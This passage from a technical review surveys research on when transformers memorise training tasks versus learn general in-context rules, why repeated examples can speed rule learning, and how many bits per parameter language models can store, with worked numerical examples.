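Here w·x is the sum of each input number multiplied by its weight. The network has to predict each target from the pairs before it, so it must work out the weights from the prompt.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a list of tasks from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For every training sequence, they picked one task from the list and generated new inputs and new noise. A standard run used 128 million sequences, all different.

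They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the task is on the training list. It averages the listed tasks, weighting each by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the pairs in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor assumes only that the task came from the normal distribution. It uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weights to data while keeping them small.

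For a simpler case, suppose each task is a single slope, the training list contains −1, 0.5 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt contains the pairs (1, 1.1) and (2, 2.0), which suggest a slope of about 1. The total squared errors for the three listed slopes are 20.4, 1.4 and 4.8, respectively. The memorising predictor therefore puts more than 99% of the weight on the slope 0.5, and for an input of 3 it predicts about 1.5. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.97 and predicts 2.9.

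If the true slope is on the list, the memorising predictor soon identifies it almost exactly, while ridge regression is still averaging out the noise. No predictor has a lower average loss than the memorising predictor on sequences from the training source, so training on fresh data favours it, even though it fails on tasks outside the list.

### The task-diversity threshold

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' networks closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, and with about 33,000 they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks. By then their loss on the training tasks was higher than that of the memorising predictor, which is the best solution to the problem they were trained on, and falling short of it let them do well on new tasks.

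Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of sequences per task. With shorter lists of tasks, more sequences moved the network towards the memorising predictor. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), above which more sequences moved the network towards ridge regression. They call this point the task-diversity threshold, and it was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of updates. In a smaller network, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training for four times as long didn't change it.

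In a standard run with 32,768 tasks, each task came up about 3,900 times, so a network can train on thousands of sequences from every task without memorising the tasks. The network has more parameters than the roughly 260,000 numbers in the list of tasks, so lack of storage is not an obvious explanation. But to use the list, the network would also have to compare the prompt with every task on it. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had just learned a blurred version of the list. They blurred the memorising predictor by whatever amount most improved its results on new tasks, and the network still did better.

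The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, reaching about 2¹⁶ for tasks with 32 weights. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights, which is exponential. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. In the smaller network, extra layers or width raised the threshold.

### Weighing loss against complexity

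Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* why a network would learn the generalising solution at all when the memorising one has a lower loss. They trained small transformers in three settings, mostly with 4 to 4,096 tasks.

In the setting they call Balls & Urns, each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types, and each sequence is a series of draws from one urn, replacing the ball each time. The memorising predictor compares the counts so far with every urn on the list. The generalising predictor gives each type a probability of

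(times it has appeared + 1) / (number of draws + number of types).

Another setting is linear regression, much as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. The third is classification, where each sequence lists labelled items and ends with a noisy version of one of them, which the network has to label. The memorising predictor uses the item's label from training and ignores the labels in the sequence. The generalising predictor bases its answer on the labels of similar items earlier in the sequence.

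The same pattern appeared in all three. After a fixed amount of training, networks behaved like the memorising predictor if the list was short and like the generalising predictor if it was long. With lists of intermediate length, a network first behaved much like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. This transient generalisation reverses the order of events in grokking. Varma and colleagues' account is that networks end up using the general rule in grokking because it is more efficient. With a finite list of tasks, however, the memorising predictor has the lower loss even on fresh sequences, so longer training can favour it.

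Wurgaft and colleagues model training as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a preference between two hypotheses and revises it as evidence comes in. The hypotheses here are the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term is the evidence, where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training source. The rest is a penalty for complexity, where K_M and K_G are the sizes in bits of the memorising and generalising predictors. To estimate these sizes, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a program, used four tools to compress the code together with any data it needs, and took the smallest result. The memorising program has to include the whole list, so K_M grows with the number of tasks, while K_G does not. α, β and γ come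 from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

A perfect Bayesian learner would gather evidence in proportion to the number of training steps, N, but neural networks use their data less efficiently. Their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with a gap of A/n^α after n steps. The sum of these gaps over N steps is proportional to N^(1−α), and Wurgaft and colleagues use it to work out how many examples the network has effectively learned from. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.

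The model then gives the memorising predictor a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and the generalising predictor the rest. The network's output should match the weighted average of the two.

### Why a network may generalise first

Early in training there is little evidence, so the complexity penalty has more influence and the network uses the generalising predictor. The evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed. If memorising gives even slightly lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty and the network switches to memorising.

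As an invented example, suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, and memorising has a loss advantage of 0.05 and a complexity penalty of 20. After 90,000 steps, η is 0.05 × 300 − 20 = −5, so the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.7%. The two predictors have equal weight at 160,000 steps, and by 250,000 steps the memorising predictor's weight is 99.3%.

| Case | Loss advantage | Complexity penalty | Steps until the switch |
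|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.05 | 20 | 160,000 |
| Twice as many tasks | 0.04 | 30 | 562,500 |
| Original list, wider network | 0.05 | 10 | 40,000 |

A longer list delays the switch in two ways. It takes more space to store, and it leaves fewer gaps between the listed tasks, so the two predictors agree more often and the loss advantage shrinks. In the example, doubling the list multiplies the ratio of penalty to advantage by about 1.9. Evidence grows only as the square root of N, so the wait for the switch becomes about 3.5 times as long. If the two predictors became practically identical, the switch might never happen.

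In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks switched to memorising more readily, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. A smaller β shrinks the penalty for a complex solution, as in the last row of the table. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging a small network raised its task-diversity threshold. But β is a fitted number, so it measures how much weaker the penalty is in wider networks without explaining why.

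The formula made accurate predictions for combinations of training time and task diversity that Wurgaft and colleagues had left out of the fit. Over 72 sets of experiments, each with 11 training runs, its predictions had a mean R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 for linear regression and were similarly close in the other settings. It also predicted that the time before the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and this happened in Balls & Urns. In the two longest experiments, of 2 million and 10 million steps, the networks switched to memorising even more slowly than predicted.

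The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the account. A short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification experiments, the compressed sizes failed to explain why networks memorised short lists, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit.

They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but faster towards the memorising one. They expect such networks to switch to memorising eventually. However, these experiments used far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' thresholds, and the targets had about an eighth of the noise, which makes tasks easier to tell apart. The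 larger networks with 33,000 tasks might therefore never have switched.

### Separate circuits for memorising and generalising

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the mechanisms behind the two predictors in two-layer transformers. Their tasks were Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

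Networks that generalised used an induction head, the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues' networks used to continue repeated strings. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. Networks that memorised used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes over the sequence. The resulting numbers identify the chain, and a later layer uses them to retrieve the chain's transition probabilities from the network's weights. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the numbers from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network used the first chain's probabilities to make its predictions.

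With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without ever forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between memorising and forming an induction head. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. To test this, they slowed the formation of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold number of chains. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks formed an induction head and others did not, depending on their random starting weights.

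With more than 94 chains, networks generalised first and began to memorise later. The delay rose steeply with the number of chains, and extrapolating the curve gives an infinite delay at about 7,000. Beyond that, Gibson and colleagues expect a network to keep generalising indefinitely, because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many transition tables. No finite run can confirm this, but the share of chains that the networks memorised fell as the number of chains grew, and extending that trend gives a similar limit of about 5,000.

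A capacity limit of this kind could reconcile the two earlier studies. Generalisation would be temporary below the limit, as Wurgaft and colleagues found, and permanent above it, as Raventós and colleagues proposed. The limit depends on retrieval as well as storage. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit about tenfold.

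### Predicting the switch without fitting

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula needs three fitted numbers. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing for Balls & Urns directly from the data. It describes the urns as topics and the balls as words, so a document is a series of random words from one topic.

With D topics and a vocabulary of V words, learning the topics means estimating about D × V probabilities. After n training tokens, errors in these estimates add about DV/2n nats to the loss. A network can also learn the generalising rule, which predicts words from the word counts in a document. If this rule is a general linear map, it has V² numbers to estimate, and errors in them add about V²/2n nats, however many topics there are. The network should learn the rule once this added loss is smaller than the reduction in loss the rule provides,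 and learn the topics once n exceeds DV. If there are many more topics than words in the vocabulary, it should learn the rule first.

For 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, DV is about 16,000 tokens, or 128 documents of 128 words. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely across a range of vocabularies and numbers of topics. As the amount of data passed DV, the transformers' loss on documents from the training topics fell further and their loss on new topics rose. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will always stop using the general method as its data grow, unless something limits its parameters or its training. Their theory depends on the number of different documents, not on how often the network trains on each, so repetition does not cause this change.

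They also consider the word "memorising" misleading here, because the network stores the topics and not the documents. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, even perfect knowledge of the topics would not count as unintended memorisation, since the topics are part of the source. A network that has learned the topics generalises to new documents about them, and it resembles a lookup table only when given a topic outside the list.

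In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu and Letey (2024) analysed an earlier solvable model, a simplified transformer on linear regression, and found a sharp transition from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks increases. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that this model can't represent the memorising predictor exactly, so it doesn't switch back to memorising when it has more data.

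In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculated the whole course of training for a similar model on a fixed set of prompts, each with its own task. With ten prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. Since every update used the same prompts, we can't tell from these results whether a model memorised tasks or examples.

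*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) also uses a fixed set of prompts, but draws them from a separate pool of tasks and calculates one error for pool tasks and another for new tasks. It compares two designs for nonlinear problems. A model that transforms its inputs before the attention step can do better on the pool tasks when the pool is small and prompts are plentiful. A model that learns a transformation after that step usually needs fewer prompts to reach a low error. Whether a model memorises its tasks can therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

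### What is a task in natural text?

In all these experiments, the researchers defined the tasks themselves. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sort a language corpus into tasks or measure its task diversity. A French newspaper column about cooking, for example, could be grouped with other texts by language, genre, subject or author. If each language is a task, a corpus contains at most a few thousand tasks, but if each combination of author and subject is a task, it may contain many millions. What counts as a task may also depend on the model, as what counts as a semantic duplicate does.

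Counting tasks may not be the right measure of diversity either. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity through the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks occupy. Under this definition, diversity can speed up training, because a network first learns the structure the tasks share and then learns their differences much faster. It can also let a network generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training.

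Every task on the lists in these experiments had about the same probability, whereas in text a few tasks are common and many are rare. By the value formula, memorising a common task is worth much more for the space it uses than memorising a rare one. A language model might therefore memorise common kinds of document and use a general method for rare ones, in which case no single threshold would describe it.

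This is also hard to test on a language model. Raventós and colleagues could draw a new regression task from a known distribution and be sure it wasn't on the list. But a new request to a language model may have semantic duplicates in the training data, and there is no exact formula for either predictor to compare with the model's answers.

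## Can repeated examples teach a rule that fresh ones do not?

On several mathematical tasks, a network that keeps reusing 25 million examples learns the rule much better than one trained on a billion different examples, and sometimes it is the only one of the two that learns the rule at all. The billion examples contain far more information about the rule, so the amount of information in the training data is not all that affects how well a network learns.

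### Fewer examples, more repeats

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with up to 35 million parameters on three tasks. The first was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to a million. The second was to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. The third was to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. A program generated all the examples, so Charton and Kempe knew exactly how often each one repeated.

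They fixed the training budget, which is the total number of examples a network trains on, counting repeats. They then varied the number of different examples. A budget of 600 million could mean 600 million examples used once or 50 million used 12 times, for the same amount of computation. On the remainder task, the results were:

| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Networks reaching 99% |
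|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| 600 million | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The networks with fresh examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Even after 2 billion fresh examples, none had learned the task, while five of 19 networks that reused 100 million examples had. Fresh examples might still work eventually, as they do in sparse parity, but repetition helped networks learn the rule much sooner.

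Networks trained to find greatest common divisors were scored on how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they could recognise. After a billion training examples, networks that reused 25 million pairs recognised 62 on average, while those for which almost every pair was new recognised 27. Networks with only a million pairs did well at first, but soon overfitted and stalled at 21. On the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, four of 30 small transformers trained on repeated data reached 99% accuracy, while none of the five trained on fresh data learned anything. Unlike networks that grok, these networks did not fit their training data long before they generalised.

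### Two-set training

Charton and Kempe combined the repetition that a small dataset allows with the protection against overfitting that a large one gives. Their method, two-set training, repeats a random subset of the examples often and uses the rest once or a few times. On the remainder task, they repeated 25 million examples 18 times and used another 150 million once, which again makes 600 million counting repeats. Accuracy reached 92%, compared with 3% for 600 million single-use examples. It was 68% with 2.5 million examples repeated 60 times and 450 million used once.

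The repeated set could be tiny. In one task, networks learned to compute greatest common divisors. A quarter of their training examples came from a repeated set of 50,000 pairs, and the rest were fresh. These networks recognised 67 divisors, compared with 25 for networks trained only on fresh pairs. Each repeated pair appeared about 3,000 times, but only once in every 200,000 examples.

The choice of examples to repeat mattered little. Sets chosen for easy numbers or rare divisors were seldom better than random ones. Replacing the repeated set with a new one after 10 to 100 repetitions made no difference either, so the networks apparently didn't need a lasting memory of particular examples. However, they learned only when each batch mixed repeated and fresh examples. Charton and Kempe left the cause as an open question.

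### What a second step on the same example adds

Theorists had already found one way in which reuse can help, in a problem called a single-index model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve, and the label depends on a single weighted sum of them:

y = g(z), where z = x·θ.

The learner has to find the hidden weights θ. There are d of them, so it needs at least about d examples.

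Suppose g(z) = z³ − 3z. For positive z, the label is negative up to about 1.7 and positive above that, and the two parts cancel, making the average of y × z zero. The average of y × z² is also zero. A network with random initial weights therefore gets almost no indication of which way to move. Its overlap with θ is about 1/√d at first, and the pull towards θ is proportional to the square of this overlap, or 1/d. One-pass training needs about d² examples to find the direction, ignoring logarithmic factors.

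Theorists describe this limit with statistical queries, in which a learner receives only averages over the data, each with a small error. A correlational query returns the average of the label multiplied by some function of the input. A general statistical query can average any function of the input and label, such as an input multiplied by the cube of the label. A gradient step on fresh data with the usual squared loss uses only correlational queries, because the label enters the gradient only as a multiplier.

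The average of y × z is zero, but the average of y³ × z is 324, because cubing gives more weight to the largest labels, and those have the same sign as z. A learner that could cube the labels would find the direction of θ straight away.

Taking two steps on the same example has a similar effect. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a single neuron that outputs σ(w·x), where σ is a curved function and the weights w start at zero. They leave out the part of the gradient that doesn't involve the label. The first step, with learning rate η, moves the weights to ησ′(0)yx. When the neuron processes the same example again, w·x is proportional to y, so the second step is proportional to

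y × σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) × x.

The label now appears both inside σ′ and in front of it, so expanding this expression can produce terms such as y³. If the second step uses a fresh example instead, the label inside σ′ comes from the first example, and the new label is still only a multiplier. The first example contained the useful information, but one gradient step couldn't extract it.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested this on a cubic function of this kind with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the network clearly overlapped with θ, while a network trained in one pass on new batches learned nothing. Lee and colleagues proved that reusing batches lets a suitably trained two-layer network learn any polynomial g from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

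The repeat can come immediately. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) show in *Repetita Iuvant* that a network that takes two gradient steps on each example before discarding it learns almost all hidden directions in roughly d log d steps, including in problems with several directions. Reuse can bring a smaller gain even when g is nearly a square. For this case, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) find in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that about d examples are enough if every step uses all of them, compared with d log d for one-pass training.

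One exception is a function with g(z) = g(−z), because no transformation of the label can distinguish θ from −θ. Dandi and colleagues proved that training on a reused batch of this size can't find the direction in any fixed number of steps. Sparse parity is another hard case because its labels can be written as +1 and −1, so any function of a label y has the form a + by. Cubing y, for instance, gives y again. If this theory were the whole explanation, repetition shouldn't help with sparse parity.

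### A small sample against every possible input

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a small sample helped a network learn a rule faster. The rule depended on six secret positions in a string of 20 bits. They trained one two-layer network on all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible strings and another on a random 2¹⁴ (16,384), using the whole dataset in every update. The network with the small sample learned the rule in 1,500 steps, while the other needed more than 2,000. Each step on the small sample also took a 64th of the computation, so learning the rule took roughly a hundredth of the computation overall.

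This comparison rules out several explanations. Both networks trained on all their examples at every step, so the difference can't come from repeating examples for only one of them. Neither network had noise from randomly chosen batches. The larger dataset contained every possible string with its correct label, so the small sample can't have held information about the rule that the larger one lacked.

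Liu and colleagues trace the speed-up to how the layers grow. The first layer has to find the secret positions, and the second multiplies the first layer's output by a weight *a*. The first layer's gradient is proportional to *a*, which starts close to zero, so the first layer learns very slowly until *a* has grown.

They analyse this in a simplified network with one neuron and two secret positions. Its second-layer weight, a, grows at a rate set by the average of y(w·x)² over the training set. Over all possible strings, positive and negative labels nearly cancel, so the average is about 1/d. In a random sample of N strings, they cancel less completely by chance, and the average is about 1/√N. With d = 100, this is 0.01 for all strings but about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000. The second layer therefore grows about three times as fast on the sample, and the first layer starts learning sooner.

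Liu and colleagues proved that training on a small sample first and then on all strings can reduce the number of steps in this setting. The proof applies only when N is between d and d², and it guarantees success only with some fixed probability. The experiment with six secret positions does not meet those conditions, so the evidence for the same mechanism there comes from interventions.

### Random labels and layer-wise adjustments

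If a small sample helps only by making the second layer grow, its labels shouldn't need to be correct. Liu and colleagues first trained a network on a small set of strings with random labels, then switched to the large dataset with correct ones. This sped up learning about as much as starting with a small set of correctly labelled strings. Transformers on modular addition also learned faster from fresh examples after a first phase on a small set with shuffled answers. Random labels can't teach a network anything about parity or addition, so the benefit must come from how the first phase changes its weights.

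Liu and colleagues then adjusted the layers directly. Making the first layer's starting weights smaller and the other layers' larger closed the gap between the small sample and the full set of strings. Giving the first layer a much higher learning rate than the second also greatly reduced the gap. However, finding the right settings took a large search, whereas the small sample worked well over a wide range of settings.

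The explanation is less complete for transformers, the networks Charton and Kempe used. Rescaling the weights that control attention narrowed the gap but didn't always close it. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, removed the gap in simpler networks but not in transformers. The theory also doesn't explain why Charton and Kempe had to mix repeated and fresh examples within each batch, since Liu and colleagues got a speed-up by using the small set first.

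So and colleagues attributed the advantage of small samples in the cellular automaton rule 90 to accidental patterns that make the first predictions easier. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on parity. The speed-up remained when they chose small samples in which each input bit was balanced, overall and within each label. Accidental patterns in single bits are therefore not the main cause in parity, but they may still matter for rule 90. Small samples also do not always lead to the rule. So and colleagues' networks could fit small sets for rule 150, which is parity with three cells, but rarely generalised.

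Repetition can also help a transformer learn where to look. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a task in which the answer depends on just one item in a long sequence. The network has to learn both which position matters and how to turn the item there into an answer, and progress on either is slow without the other. Zucchet and colleagues made the same item appear in that position in a fraction p of the sequences. The network quickly learned to handle this item, which strengthened its attention to the right position and sped up learning for all other items. In a simplified model, the length of the initial plateau is proportional to

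T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²),

where T is the length of the sequence and d is the number of values in each item. With d = 64, repeating one item in half the sequences cuts the plateau to about a quarter. The network also improved sooner on test sequences without the repeated item, but in the long run repetition slowed learning.

In all these cases, repetition helps gradient descent find the rule without adding any information about it. The one-pass argument still holds, but the gradient on fresh data can be so weak at the start that a network makes almost no progress. Reusing a sample can help the network start learning.

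Liu and colleagues note that nobody has found such a reduction in computation for linear regression, where no layer has to learn before another can. In their experiments, the advantage of repeating examples grew with deeper networks and harder tasks but shrank with wider networks. They don't expect to see it directly in most web text, which already contains many near-duplicates and has less clear structure than arithmetic.

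### Repeated solutions in fine-tuning

Developers often teach a pretrained model to reason by fine-tuning it on long worked solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept training at 51,200 updates, each on one solution, and varied how many times the model saw each solution. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 solutions than after one pass over 51,200. The tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

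The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. By then its loss on other solutions had risen substantially, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Too much repetition hurt the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 29% after eight passes but only 12% after 128.

Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. After a single pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Its GPQA score after one pass was 11.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, which suggests that low scores partly reflected missing answers rather than bad reasoning.

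Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. With 6,400 updates and 16 passes, the model scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems after training on wrong solutions and 37.3% after correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model already has, but they leave the cause open. In Charton and Kempe's experiments, by contrast, networks started from random weights and had to learn the arithmetic itself.

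### Drilled solutions and later training

A test right after fine-tuning can miss harm from repetition. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, training only an adapter (a small set of added weights). A "drilled" model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and a second model trained on 4,480 solutions once each. A third trained on the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems, close to the original model's score.

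Sheikh next trained the same adapters for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The drilled model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. After brief training at three times the learning rate, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, and the others again lost no accuracy. The model with new solutions had trained on the same few problems, so the drop came from repeating the exact texts.

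The effect had the same direction in further training runs and in other models, but its size varied almost fivefold between sets of drilled solutions. Sheikh found that drilling had left larger weights in the adapter, so later updates changed the model about 1.6 times as much. Merging the adapter into the original weights and starting a new one prevented the damage from the epoch of everyday instructions, but not the damage from the harsher training. Five updates on new worked solutions restored nearly all of the model's accuracy, so it hadn't lost its ability to reason.

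These experiments concern a skill the model already had, but Sheikh also tried to teach it a new one, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The original model got only 0.2% of these problems right. After training on worked solutions, the drilled model solved 37.9% of new problems, the one that saw each solution once solved 66.3%, and the one that saw new solutions to the same problems scored in between. Repetition hindered learning here, whereas Charton and Kempe found that it helped. But the networks that succeeded on their remainder task had millions of different examples, and those with the smallest datasets failed. The drilled model may have had too few different examples to learn the procedure.

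## What happens when the data exceed what a model can store?

Pretraining corpora contain far more text than any model could store. To find out how much more, researchers first have to measure how much a model can store.

### Filling a model with random strings

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage, because a model can predict much of it from general patterns. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored something about them. Morris and colleagues defined unintended memorisation in bits and used random strings to measure capacity in their 2025 paper, which appeared in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits. If a trained model's total loss on a string is 100 bits, the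 model has stored the other 604 bits.

Over n strings, the total is

memorisation = 704 × n − (the model's total loss in bits).

While the dataset is small, the model memorises everything, and each extra string adds 704 bits to the total it stores. Eventually the total stops rising, and that level is the model's capacity. A model with a million parameters levels off at about 3.6 million bits, enough for roughly 5,100 strings. If it trains on 50,000 strings, it still stores about 3.6 million bits, an average of 72 of the 704 bits in each string.

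Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity on the small ones, which had at most about 20 million parameters and trained for a million updates on batches of 2,048 strings. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

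If the same figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Llama-2 70B had a loss of about 2.2 bits per token on the Pile, so even a good model leaves about a thousand times more information unpredicted per token than the 8-billion-parameter model could store. The smaller model therefore can't store the whole corpus word for word, but it could store many passages. At 2 bits of surprise per token, a 50-token passage takes up 100 bits, so 29 billion bits would hold 290 million such passages if the model stored nothing else.

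### Capacity for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained transformers on invented biographies and counted only the bits in the facts themselves, since a phrase such as "was born on" gives no information about a particular person. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender came to 47.6 bits. In a set of a million people, each name, drawn from 160 million possibilities, added about 7 bits, so the whole set contained about 55 million bits.

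Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. A model stored nearly all the facts if it had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits, or about 30 million parameters for the million people. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also found only a small gain from 32-bit numbers. Both results suggest that precision isn't the main limit once each parameter has about 8 bits.

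Reaching 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Exact repeats were rare because a program chose new sentence templates and a new order for each exposure, from more than 10 trillion possible versions of each biography. A fact could therefore appear 1,000 times in training without any paragraph repeating. Other models trained for 1,000 passes on one fixed biography per person and stored slightly less. Allen-Zhu and Li think these models wasted capacity on sentence structure. In earlier work, they had found that models trained on such fixed text could recite the facts but hardly ever use them to answer questions.

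Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, suspected that earlier studies had undertrained their models, so they gave each fact up to 40,000 exposures and searched extensively for good training settings. The facts were random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with a separate token for every name. The team looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a whole dataset perfectly, and found that the width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grew much faster, because a transformer also has a table with a row of parameters for every token, and this table grew with the dataset. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the table held 99% of the parameters. When they counted all the parameters, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter,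 very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

Capacity can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye) estimates it for small transformers trained with dropout and strong weight decay, both of which discourage memorisation.

| Study | What the models stored | Exposures to each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Many thousands near capacity | 3.5–3.8 |
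| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | 1,000 | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | 100 | About 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples (larger datasets) | Up to 40,000 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | About 0.8 |

The studies count different things, so their figures needn't agree. A model trained on biographies also has to store sentence patterns, which don't count towards its total, whereas every token of a random string counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates models' undisclosed sizes from the facts they can reproduce, takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

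In every row of the table, the models were trained on each item many times. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what a model could store about text that appears once in training, and the true amount is probably much smaller. Cutting exposures from 1,000 to 100 halved capacity for facts. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the training mix included people who appeared about once or less on average, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Common facts are different, because one pass over a web corpus may repeat them thousands of times in different words.

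### From random strings to web text

Morris and colleagues next trained models on web text, which has patterns a model can generalise from. They used FineWeb, an already deduplicated collection, and cut it into sequences of 64 tokens. This created new duplicates, between 1% and 2% of the sequences, which they also removed. To calculate unintended memorisation, they used a reference model trained on more web text in place of the true source, which nobody knows.

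When trained on little text, the models memorised nearly all of it, as they had with random strings. Unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until it approached the capacity measured earlier. It then fell, whereas with random strings it had stayed level. Models trained on the largest text datasets held less information about their particular training sequences than models trained on medium-sized datasets.

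Morris and colleagues also gave models the beginning of a sequence and checked whether they completed it exactly. Models with small training sets could complete almost all their training sequences. As the training set grew, this rate fell until it matched the rate for sequences the models had never seen, which they could complete only by generalising. These rates are averages over carefully deduplicated text, and a few memorised sequences among millions would barely change them. It also became harder to tell from a model's losses whether a given text had been in its training set as the data further exceeded the model's capacity.

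The loss on unseen text fell at first as the dataset grew, rose to a peak near the point where the information in the dataset matched the model's capacity, and then fell again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

### Why more data can make predictions worse

Linear regression shows how such a peak arises. Suppose a learner has to find 100 hidden weights from n examples. Each example consists of 100 random inputs from a bell curve and a target, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1. The squares of the hidden weights add up to 10. The learner chooses the weights that fit the examples best and, if several choices fit equally well, the one with the smallest total size. Its expected squared error on new examples, leaving out their own noise, is

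10 × (1 − n/100) + n/(99 − n) when n is below 99, and

100/(n − 101) when n is above 101.
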